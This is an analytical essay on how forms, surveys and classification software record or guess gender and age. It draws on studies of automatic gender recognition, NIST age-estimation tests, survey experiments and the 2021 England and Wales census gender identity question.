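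The evidence covers one round of selection, so it does not show whether the gap grows over time, as it did between Nora and Omar. The gap might even shrink. Hospitals widely believe that the programmes reduce costs, so patients who get a place may have lower scores the next year. Those without a place may get sicker, end up in hospital and become expensive enough to qualify. Their scores would then reflect their needs, but only after the illness the programme was supposed to prevent.

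## When software assigns the category itself

Software can also guess a person's category, whereas a form, even one with too few options, records an answer that somebody gave. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin estimated riders' gender from their faces and gave women a discount for International Women's Day in 2019. A woman the machine classified as a man would have paid full price, and could have objected only if she noticed and found somebody to tell.

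People who fill in a form can see the question, so they can lie, leave the page or complain that their answer is missing. A person in front of a camera may not know that software is classifying them, and may not be a customer. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a proposal for billboards that would advertise cars to passing men and dresses to passing women.

### How a face becomes "male" or "female"

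Developers of automatic gender recognition, software that guesses gender from photographs or videos, typically work in four steps:

1. They choose the labels, almost always "male" and "female".
2. Annotators look at a large number of faces and give each one a label.
3. The developers train a program on these photographs. The program computes a score from 0 to 1 for each face, and training adjusts the calculation until faces labelled "female" score close to 1 and the others close to 0.
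4. For a new photograph, the program returns "female" if the score is at least 0.5 and "male" otherwise.

The score for "male" is then 1 minus the score for "female", so the winning label always has a score of at least 0.5. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) found this pattern in commercial services. (This is Jed Brubaker, not Rogers Brubaker, who criticised Fourcade and Healy.) One service, Clarifai, scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, which is practically a tie, but one label still had to win. Three of the eight services that classified gender gave developers no score, so developers using them could not tell a near tie from a clear result.

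A score near 0.5 means that the face resembles both sets of training photographs about equally, perhaps because the picture is blurred. It does not mean that the person is non-binary, and a non-binary person can easily get a score close to 0 or 1.

The program learns to match the annotators' opinions, and developers usually test it on more photographs labeled the same way. If an annotator labels a non-binary person "female", the test counts "female" as correct and "male" as an error. Both answers are wrong, but a test with only those two labels cannot record that.

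Keyes quotes researchers who were discussing their own program's errors, including a photograph that it had tagged as female. They suspected that the photograph showed "a man in a wig". They might have been right, or the person might have been a trans woman, but nobody had asked. The researchers decided whether the output counted as an error by guessing a stranger's gender.

### What researchers meant by gender

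Keyes wanted to know how common such assumptions were, and searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences for papers on automatic gender recognition. The search found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017. Keyes checked whether each one treated gender as having only two categories, as impossible to change, and as a matter of physical features:

| Papers | Number | Two categories | Unchangeable | Physical |
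|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly about gender | 28 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Gender as a test case for a general method | 30 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All | 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

Most of the remaining papers did not discuss what gender is, and some used beards or lipstick as cues instead of bone structure, so they did not necessarily reflect a broader idea of gender.

The figure for two categories is the most reliable, because anyone can check which labels a dataset contains. The evidence for the belief that gender cannot change is weaker, because Keyes had to infer it from hints, such as a paper that listed gender with age and race as "biological traits". A program that guesses gender from one photograph can work the same way whether or not its developers think a person's gender can change.

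Keyes also examined 12 papers that used such software as a tool, mostly to study social networks. None of them mentioned transgender people or any limitation in how the software defined gender. One reported an average confidence of about 95% as a sign that the method was sound, but the software computed its own confidence scores, which can be high even when its answers are wrong.

Another paper checked the software better by comparing its guesses with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Among users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom", the software labelled 82% as female, and among those who used words such as "husband" or "dude", it labelled 86% as male. Its label conflicted with the self-description of about one user in six. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with how anyone defines gender, since people also use pictures of their children or partners.

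### Photographs labelled by the people in them

Scheuerman and colleagues avoided relying on annotators' guesses by using labels that people had chosen for themselves. They first studied the documentation and output of ten commercial image analysis services. Eight classified gender, always with two values. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials, while Clarifai called its field "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". Clarifai's wording was more accurate, because a photograph shows only how somebody looks.

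The researchers then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags. Each showed one clear, mostly visible face. They ran the pictures through five services, of which four returned a gender:

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% (Clarifai) | 100% (Microsoft) |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% (Amazon) | 99.4% (Microsoft) |
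| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% (Clarifai) | 94.3% (IBM) |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% (Amazon) | 76.0% (Clarifai) |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros were predictable without a test because there were only two labels. One genderqueer user had written in capital letters that nobody should call them a girl or "she", but every service that returned a gender classified them as female.

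The software's overall accuracy depends heavily on whom a test includes. If the four groups in the upper rows count equally, the average is about 88%. Adding the other three groups lowers it to about 51%. A company that tests only on men and women who are not transgender could truthfully advertise about 98% accuracy.

The hashtags are better evidence of gender than a stranger's guess, but some of the people who used #man were probably trans men. People who tag a picture #transman may also differ from trans men who never mention being trans, for example because they are posting about an early stage of their transition. The figures therefore show a large gap between these sets of pictures, but they don't give the error rate for all trans men.

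Scheuerman and colleagues say that such errors can cause what Bowker and Star call torque. The captions in their study include people's distress at being misgendered. For example, a trans woman spent an hour getting ready, and then someone in a shop called her "sir". But a person misgendered her, not software, and torque requires someone to act on a label, which nobody did in the experiment.

Google's service had no gender field, but its general image labels could still assign gender. It labelled a trans man with long hair and lipstick "lady". In February 2020 Google told developers that it would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. IBM announced that June that it was giving up general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire gender classification from its face service. The accuracy figures therefore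 apply to the services on the market in 2019.

### From a face to "adult"

Microsoft said it would retire age estimation at the same time, but other companies have developed it further because governments increasingly require websites to keep minors out. Asking for a date of birth does little to stop children, who can enter any year. In the UK, sites that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, does not accept users' own statements as such a check, but it lists facial age estimation as a method that can qualify.

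Unlike gender, age has an agreed definition, and most people have an official record of it, so researchers can compare a program's age estimates with birth dates. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report that the American standards institute NIST keeps updating, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) did this with about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests.

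The program first estimates an age, such as 23.4 years, from a person's face. A separate rule then uses the estimate to assign a category. Under a policy called Challenge-25, a site for adults accepts anyone with an estimate of 25 or more and asks everyone else for further proof of age. The seven-year margin above 18 allows for errors.

In the August 2025 edition, the best program estimated that 1.9% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, and the worst estimated that 52% were. The best programs have continued to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of wrongly accepted minors in NIST's May 2026 Challenge-25 results was 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

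A higher challenge age keeps out more minors but sends more adults to a second check. Hanaoka and colleagues' results for one of the better programs, from the company Regula, illustrate the trade-off:

| Challenge age | Minors accepted | Adults sent to a second check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The column for minors covers ages 13 to 17 and gives younger children less weight because they are less likely to try to pass the check. The column for adults weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, which hides large differences between ages. With a challenge age of 25, the same program accepted only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds. Nearly every 18-year-old would need a second check to be classified as an adult, while a 50-year-old would hardly ever need one.

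Sex affects the result too, even if a site never asks for it. The newest program from the British company Yoti gave 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 an estimated age of 25 or more, compared with 0.8% of boys. Regula's program did the same for about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and for none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. NIST used region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, which its photographs did not record.

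These results come from fairly good pictures. All the figures above from the 2025 edition are based on immigration-office photographs. NIST describes these as having a plain background, and people took off their glasses for them. The programs may do worse on a phone picture taken in a dark bedroom. Hanaoka and colleagues also tested the programs on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost every day since 2000. Estimates from one day to the next differed by an average of one to three years, depending on the program.

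### A cut-off at sixteen

Australia has a harder problem, because its cut-off separates younger teenagers from older ones. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. According to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*, the law sets no enforceable standard of accuracy, and platforms don't have to check every user's age.

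Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that in October 2024 the best program in NIST's tests had an average error of 1.88 years for people aged 13 to 16. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 2.4 years. A rule that accepts anyone estimated to be 16 or older would then let in about 34% of people on their fifteenth birthday and reject about 34% of people on their seventeenth.

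A platform could raise the threshold to 18 to leave a margin. Under the same assumption, it would accept only about 10% of 15-year-olds, but about 66% of 17-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way. Many of them have no driving licence or credit card to use as proof.

Platforms can also guess a user's age band from behaviour, such as the accounts they follow, the hours they are online or the birthday messages they get from friends, and then check only likely minors more closely. Most adults then don't have to show their face or documents, but children whom the program mistakes for adults also avoid the closer check.

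That may be happening. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers from the company that had run the government's trial of age checks opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms covered by the law. They gave an age of 16 each time, and no platform asked for proof. The test is good evidence that a false statement is enough to open an account. It is weaker evidence about how well platforms guess age from behaviour, because a new account has almost none to examine, and a platform might still identify a child some weeks later.

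Results six months into Australia's teen social media ban suggest that platforms often did not identify children who were too young. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study in which 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media. Some of them may have watched videos without an account, which the law does not forbid, so the share whom platforms wrongly classified as old enough may be lower.

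### Objecting to a guess

When a platform wrongly treats a user as a minor, the user will usually notice because something stops working. Australian guidance tells platforms to offer accessible and timely reviews. Platforms may let people prove their age with government identification, but they must always offer a reasonable alternative, according to *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*, a statement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must accept complaints from people who cannot reach content because a check got their age wrong.

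Appealing often requires more data. Someone who did not want to upload a photo of their face may have to choose between doing so and providing a document. Still, the person knows that a decision was made about their age, and their birth date can settle it.

Complaints mostly tell a platform about one kind of error. An adult who is wrongly blocked has a reason to complain, but a 14-year-old misclassified as an adult does not. A company that used only complaints to improve its system would mostly learn to let more people through. To find out how often the system mistakes minors for adults, the company has to test it on people whose ages are already known, as NIST does.

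Software's guesses about gender are harder to contest. Someone who sees an unsuitable advertisement cannot tell whether the software guessed their gender wrongly, guessed it correctly and relied on a stereotype, or did not use gender at all. Even if they find out, a review can only change the label from male to female or the reverse, which does not help a non-binary person.

### When guessing can help

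Guessing can sometimes protect people's privacy. Estimating someone's age from a picture may reveal less than an identity document, because the program doesn't need their name and the company can delete the picture afterward. This works only if the company does delete it.

Guesses can also help auditors look for discrimination where nobody recorded the relevant category. Researchers were able to find racial bias in hospital software because the hospital had recorded patients' race. A lender that never asks about gender may still treat men and women unequally, but without such a record it cannot compare how it treats them.

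An invented example shows how well guesses could fill the gap. A lender has 500 applicants who are women and 500 who are men, and approves 50% of the women and 60% of the men. An auditor guesses each applicant's gender, with the same accuracy for both groups:

| Accuracy of the guesses | Approved among "women" | Approved among "men" | Measured gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
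| 98% | 50.2% | 59.8% | 9.6 points |
| 80% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 6.0 points |

Wrong guesses mix the groups and make them look more alike. With two groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). An auditor who measures a gap of 6 points and knows that the guesses are 80% accurate can divide 6 by 0.6 to get the true gap, 10 points, without knowing which guesses were wrong.

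The correction assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If the software tends to misclassify women with short hair, and the lender also treats them differently, the corrected figure will be wrong too. The auditor also needs some people's self-reported gender to measure how accurate the guesses are.

Sometimes a guess from appearance is closer to what an auditor needs than a person's own answer. If a landlord turns away people who look like women to him, a study of his decisions has to estimate how applicants look to others. The study should then record that estimate as "perceived gender", for the same reason that "gender appearance" was a better name for Clarifai's field.

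An auditor needs only totals and can delete the individual guesses afterwards. A ticket machine has to act on each guess, so a woman it classifies as a man pays full price, even if its errors average out across all customers. But even a careful audit with two labels cannot find discrimination against non-binary people, because it counts all of them as men or women.

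## Changing the question: more options, free text or no gender field

A company that doesn't want software to guess its users' gender can ask them, but it then has to choose which answers to accept. In their last chapter, Bowker and Star give designers of classification systems three aims:

1. Decide where categories should be exact and where some ambiguity helps people work together. The vagueness of "Hispanic", for example, suited officials, activists and broadcasters alike.
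2. Keep the voices of the people who made the categories, and of the people in them, retrievable. For a gender field, this could mean storing users' own words next to any code and recording who chose the codes.
3. Notice who ends up as "other", and who decides that.

These aims tend to make people more visible, which is not always good for them. Bowker and Star draw this warning from the Iowa catalogue of nursing tasks, which even includes humour and spiritual support. Once comforting a patient is on the list, a hospital can give nurses credit for it, but a manager can also time it. Nurses also had to make serious concessions about their data before they could hope to get it into hospital information systems. Similarly, if a user can write "agender" in a gender field, the company no longer has to count that person as a man or a woman, but anyone with access to the database can find them.

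### Five designs and four tasks

The best design depends on what the company or agency wants to do with the answer. The table compares five designs on four common tasks:

| Design | Addressing a user | Medical care | Detecting discrimination | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory "male" or "female" | Wrong for some people | Does not show which organs a patient has | Compares men and women, hides everyone else | Easy to sell, partly false |
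| The same with "other" | No pronoun for "other" | Same problem | Shows a third group, but a very mixed one | Needs a rule for "other" |
| Long list | A gender does not settle a pronoun | Same problem | Most groups are too small to compare | The company will probably merge them |
| Free text | Same problem | A doctor can read it, but it may not answer the medical question | Somebody has to sort the answers | Software has to translate them |
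| No field | Use a name, or ask for a pronoun | Ask about the relevant organs | Needs another source of data | The company can still guess |

For the first two tasks, a direct question usually works better than any gender field. A trans man may have a cervix, and a woman may have had hers removed, so a clinic can't tell from "male" or "female" exactly whom to invite for cervical screening. A business that only wants to greet its online customers can do so without a title, as the EU's Court of Justice pointed out in *Mousse*.

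To detect discrimination, though, an auditor has to compare groups. In a company with 10,000 employees, 50 might be neither men nor women. If they choose from a list of 56 terms, most terms will have one person or none. The company can merge the terms for analysis and keep the original answers, but if the form's only option for these employees was "other", the company can't later separate them by term.

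For advertising, the form matters less than what the company does with the answers. Facebook's free-text box, for example, did not change the gender values that outside developers could receive.

### How people react to the question

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, asked 350 people, 212 of them non-binary, to judge five gender questions. Each participant imagined registering with a doctor, a social media site or a dating app. The table shows how many of the non-binary participants said they would refuse to fill in a compulsory form, even if they then couldn't use the service:

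| Question | Doctor | Social media | Dating app |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male or female | 20.6% | 50.7% | 78.0% |
| Male, female or other | 0% | 14.9% | 45.1% |
| Male, female or "something else", with a text box | 3.2% | 17.9% | 28.0% |
| Text box only | 6.3% | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Seven checkboxes, as many as apply | 1.6% | 10.4% | 9.8% |

A low refusal rate is poor evidence that a question collects accurate answers, because people will fill in a bad form when they need the service that requires it. About four in five would complete the two-option form to see a doctor, and every one of those entries would be wrong.

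Non-binary participants most often voted the text box the best question in all three settings, with between 49% and 61% choosing it. Men and women also preferred it for doctors and social media, but chose the checkboxes for dating. One participant pointed out that a dating app might be unable to match people who all describe themselves differently. Another liked the text box because it "interferes with unnecessary data collection".

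The sample doesn't represent the public. The researchers recruited through social media, including groups for trans people, and people hostile to the subject probably stayed away. The participants were also only imagining the forms, and one said they would "just lie" to get into a site they really wanted. A company could get better evidence by randomly showing each new user one of two versions of its form and comparing how many leave.

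Medeiros, Forest and Öhberg (2019), in *The Case for Non-Binary Gender Questions in Surveys*, tested whether a third option annoys the general public. They surveyed about 1,000 people each in the United States and Canada and 1,200 in Sweden. Half could choose only "male" or "female", and the rest could also choose "other". Everybody then rated the survey from 0 to 100. The two groups' average ratings did not differ significantly in any of the countries.

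Americans who supported neither main party and voters for Sweden's Feminist Initiative rated the survey higher when its gender question included "other". The Swedish result is easy to believe because some of that party's candidates had already refused to answer a survey with a two-option question. The American result could be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups.

The experiment eases concern about causing offence, but it gives almost no evidence about measurement. Only two respondents across the three countries chose "other". The gender question also came second to last, so the study could not show whether it would affect answers to later questions.

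Free text can provoke stronger reactions. In *How to Do Better with Gender on Surveys*, Haimson and Lottridge describe offering a text box to users of the blogging site Tumblr and to fantasy football players. The Tumblr users were delighted, while hundreds of the football players responded aggressively, some with personal attacks on the researchers.

The question is also harder to ask aloud, because many people think the answer is obvious. Castorena, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender in Comparative Survey Research*, first tried "could you please tell me your gender?" in Guatemala, and 8 of 20 people reacted with discomfort, laughter or surprise, or said how others might feel about it. Asking people to "confirm" their gender seemed to go better, although 3 of 10 were still uncomfortable.

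They then used the second wording in 34,459 interviews across 22 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The interviewers first recorded their own impression of each person's gender, and were wrong or unsure for about 0.6% of people. When asked, 1.4% of people did not answer. Asking therefore created more missing answers than it corrected errors, but an analyst can see which answers are missing and can't see which guesses are wrong. Of the 37 people who said they were neither men nor women, the interviewers had recorded 36 as one or the other.

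### Who chooses "other"

An "other" option can include people who also fit one of the main categories. The 2019 Canadian Election Study offered "a man", "a woman" and "other", and gave "trans" as an example of "other". A trans woman therefore had to choose between saying she was a woman and saying she was trans.

The 2021 study offered "man", "woman", "non-binary" and a text box, then asked separately whether the person was transgender. Albaugh, Harell and colleagues (2025) compared it with the 2019 study in *Measuring Transgender and Nonbinary Identities in Online Surveys*. The share of people recorded as neither men nor women fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, even though slightly more people were trans or non-binary in 2021. Albaugh and colleagues used the answers of similar people in 2021 to estimate that about 55% of the "other" group in 2019 were trans men or women, with a lower bound of 44%.

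The Canadian text box caused little trouble. Of the 33 people who wrote something, 14 gave an answer such as "male" or "female", 9 named another gender and 10 wrote something unusable. Somebody still had to read all 33 answers, because counting everyone who used the box as non-binary would have been wrong more often than right.

### Asking two questions

The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) recommends two questions for adults. The first asks which sex was on a person's original birth certificate, female or male. The second asks for their current gender, with the options female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", followed by a text box. American Indians and Alaska Natives can also choose "Two-Spirit", a term some of them use for their gender.

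Somebody who answers "female" and then "male" counts as a trans man, even if he never uses the word "transgender". In the 2016 National Crime Victimization Survey, only about half of the people whom the two questions identified as trans had selected "transgender".

Few people skip these questions. In that survey, 1.3% skipped at least one of them, and in the 2020 General Social Survey 0.3% did. When the General Social Survey asked the same people in 2018 and 2020, 99.4% reported the same sex at birth both times and 98.7% reported the same gender. These figures show that the questions are practical and reliable, but they don't show that the answers are right.

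Albaugh and colleagues object to the National Academies' question about current gender, which lists "transgender" beside "female" and "male" and lets people choose only one. If someone answers "male" to the earlier question about sex assigned at birth and then chooses "transgender", an analyst can't tell whether that person is a woman or non-binary. A separate yes-or-no question about being transgender would make this clear.

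Asking separately about sex at birth and current gender can also introduce errors. When people in the Household Pulse Survey left out their sex at birth, the US Census Bureau filled it in statistically. Some of these guesses conflicted with the gender people had reported, so an implausibly large number appeared to be transgender. Analysts had to remove the filled-in answers before they could count trans people.

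Anyone who sees both answers can also tell who is trans. The National Academies advise against ever asking for sex at birth alone. Where privacy protection is poor, New Zealand's guidance recommends asking people directly whether they are transgender instead of asking their sex at birth.

### The 2021 census of England and Wales

In 2021 the census of England and Wales asked people aged 16 and over, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People could tick "yes", or tick "no" and write in their gender identity. The question was voluntary, and 94% answered it. About 262,000 people, or 0.54% of adults, ticked "no". The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census, presented this as the first official figure for the size of the trans population.

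Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, thought the results implausible. The highest rate was in Newham, a London borough with many immigrants, while Brighton and Hove, well known for its LGBT community, ranked only 20th. According to the University of Oxford's *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity*, Biggs found that 2.2% of people who did not speak English well counted as trans, compared with 0.4% of those whose main language was English. He concluded that many immigrants had ticked "no" because they misunderstood the question.

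Biggs also compared the census with a petition to let trans people change their legal gender without a diagnosis. The Spectator reported almost no correlation between the two across 331 local authorities. This evidence is weaker because signatories need not be trans, and trans people in Newham may be less involved in national politics. Biggs's figures for referrals to a children's gender clinic need the same caution because they depend on whether families know about the clinic and want its help.

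The ONS first replied that some people might have misread the question, but that it still had "confidence in our gender identity estimates at a national level", as The Independent reported. It suggested that people with little English might have ticked "no" correctly but not known how to describe their gender in English. It also compared the census with a large survey of doctors' patients, which asked almost the same question. Agreement between the two could not show that the census estimates were accurate, because people could have misread both questions in the same way.

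Scotland's census of 2022 provided a better comparison. It asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?", with a short definition and examples. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) gives results by language for both censuses, from which one can calculate the share of adults recorded as trans:

| Main language | England and Wales | Scotland |
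|---|---:|---:|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Another language | 1.64% | 0.61% |
| All adults | 0.54% | 0.44% |

Among people whose main language is English, the results for Scotland and for England and Wales are nearly identical, so almost all of the difference comes from everyone else. Immigrants may differ between the two places, but it is hard to see why the proportion who are trans would be nearly three times as high in England and Wales. Confusion over the question's wording is a much better explanation.

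Even a small share of people misunderstanding the question could greatly inflate the count of trans people. About 967,000 adults in England and Wales spoke English badly or not at all, and 21,700 of them counted as trans. If their true rate was the same as for people with English as their main language, only about 4,100 were trans and the other 17,600, or four in five, ticked the wrong box. Those 17,600 would be fewer than 2 in every 100 people in the group who were not trans.

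The ONS's decision to leave the word "transgender" out of its question had seemed sensible. The National Academies report that when the ONS tested possible questions, 5% of people skipped one containing the word, while only 1% skipped one without it, which more people also found acceptable. But in the censuses the share who didn't answer was almost the same, 6.0% in England and Wales and 5.9% in Scotland. The ONS had avoided a word that might put people off, but some people could not follow the question it used instead.

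In September 2024 the ONS asked the Office for Statistics Regulation to stop treating the figures as accredited official statistics. The regulator agreed, and they are now "official statistics in development". The regulator criticised the ONS for being defensive, but found no evidence that interest groups had captured the ONS, as some critics believed. It also judged that a national figure of about 1 in 200 was probably not misleading, unlike some figures for local areas and small groups.

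Biggs, in *Counting transgender people in Britain*, says that this vindicated his criticism. It did vindicate his criticism of the question's wording and the local figures, but less so that of the national total, which is only a tenth of a percentage point above Scotland's. Biggs is on the board of Sex Matters, which campaigned against the figures, as the group's *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed* acknowledges. However, the difference between the language groups appears in the official tables, so the evidence for it does not depend on him.

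### Sex or gender by default

After the census, the British government asked the sociologist Alice Sullivan to examine how public bodies record sex and gender identity. Her *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, published in 2025, recommended that sex "should be the default target of any sex question" and that no single question should combine it with gender identity. A list such as "male, female, non-binary" has no clear target, because some people will answer about their bodies and others about their identity.

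The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) examined 101 British surveys and found similar inconsistencies. Of the questions about sex, 71 offered only "female" and "male", 6 used words such as "men" and "women", and 13 included other answers, such as "intersex" or "non-binary". Guidance for trans respondents also varied.

Whether a survey asks about sex at birth or gender hardly affects the total number of women counted in a country, but it can affect the count in small groups. Suppose that 1,000 apprentice plumbers include 975 men, 20 women who are not trans and 5 trans women. A survey of sex at birth would show 20 women, and a survey of gender would show 25. If the second survey replaces the first, the number of women seems to rise by a quarter, although nobody has joined or left.

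Three years before Sullivan, the National Academies gave nearly the opposite advice, recommending that gender be asked by default and sex at birth only alongside it. They argued that sex at birth is an imperfect guide even to a person's anatomy. Trans people may also object to revealing their sex at birth on a form where it isn't needed.

Both sides want a separate question for each fact, so they disagree mainly about which question to ask when there is room for only one. No default suits every study, because a study of how employers treat women may need data on whom the employers see as women, while a study of inherited diseases may need data on chromosomes.

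The law has since affected the British answer. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for other purposes. According to a workplan from the Government Statistical Service (2024), updated in October 2026, the new standard for sex covers both sex at birth and "certificated sex", which takes account of such a certificate.

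Neither question asks about gender identity. The statisticians have withdrawn the standard based on the 2021 census question and are still researching a replacement. They tested the new sex questions quickly because government departments needed them urgently. They have not yet tested them on people with little English, the group most likely to have misread the 2021 question.

### More than one race

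A proposal to let people choose several answers on a form can cause conflict, as it did with American racial categories. According to Bowker and Star, before the United States let people choose more than one race in 1997, multiracial people and their families marched on Washington to demand the change, while civil rights groups that feared losing resources called it a "whitewash".

The groups' fear was reasonable, because the result depends on how officials count people who tick two boxes. Suppose 30 people in a town of 100 tick only "Black", 60 tick only "White" and 10 tick both. The Black population is 30 if officials count only single answers, 40 if they count everyone who ticked "Black", and 35 if they split each double answer evenly between the two groups. In 2000 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies enforcing civil rights law to count anyone who ticked "White" and one minority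 race as a member of that minority. Under that rule the town has 40 Black residents, and the new option does not reduce the number.

In March 2024 the same office merged the questions about race and Hispanic origin into one that lets people tick everything that applies. It also added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the government had previously counted as white. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new question, but by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was reviewing the change.

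### Leaving the question out

Civil rights groups worried about losing part of a count, and removing a question can lose all of it. But many gender fields aren't used for such counts. Bouma-Sims's *How Developers (Don't) Think about Gender Privacy*, which draws on interviews with software developers, describes forms that ask for gender as widespread and probably often unnecessary. Developers may add a gender field without considering privacy.

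An organisation can also remove gender from one place and keep it in another. *Opening the Gender Box* notes that in 2018 the United States removed gender markers from the cards of Medicare, its health insurance programme for older and disabled people. A receptionist who needs only a name and a number no longer sees the patient's gender, even if the programme still records it.

Employers who want to check for discrimination can do something similar by asking applicants about gender on a separate, voluntary form that the people who make hiring decisions never see. Some applicants will skip it, which makes the figures less complete. If only one applicant writes "non-binary", a colleague may be able to work out who it was even from a table of totals.
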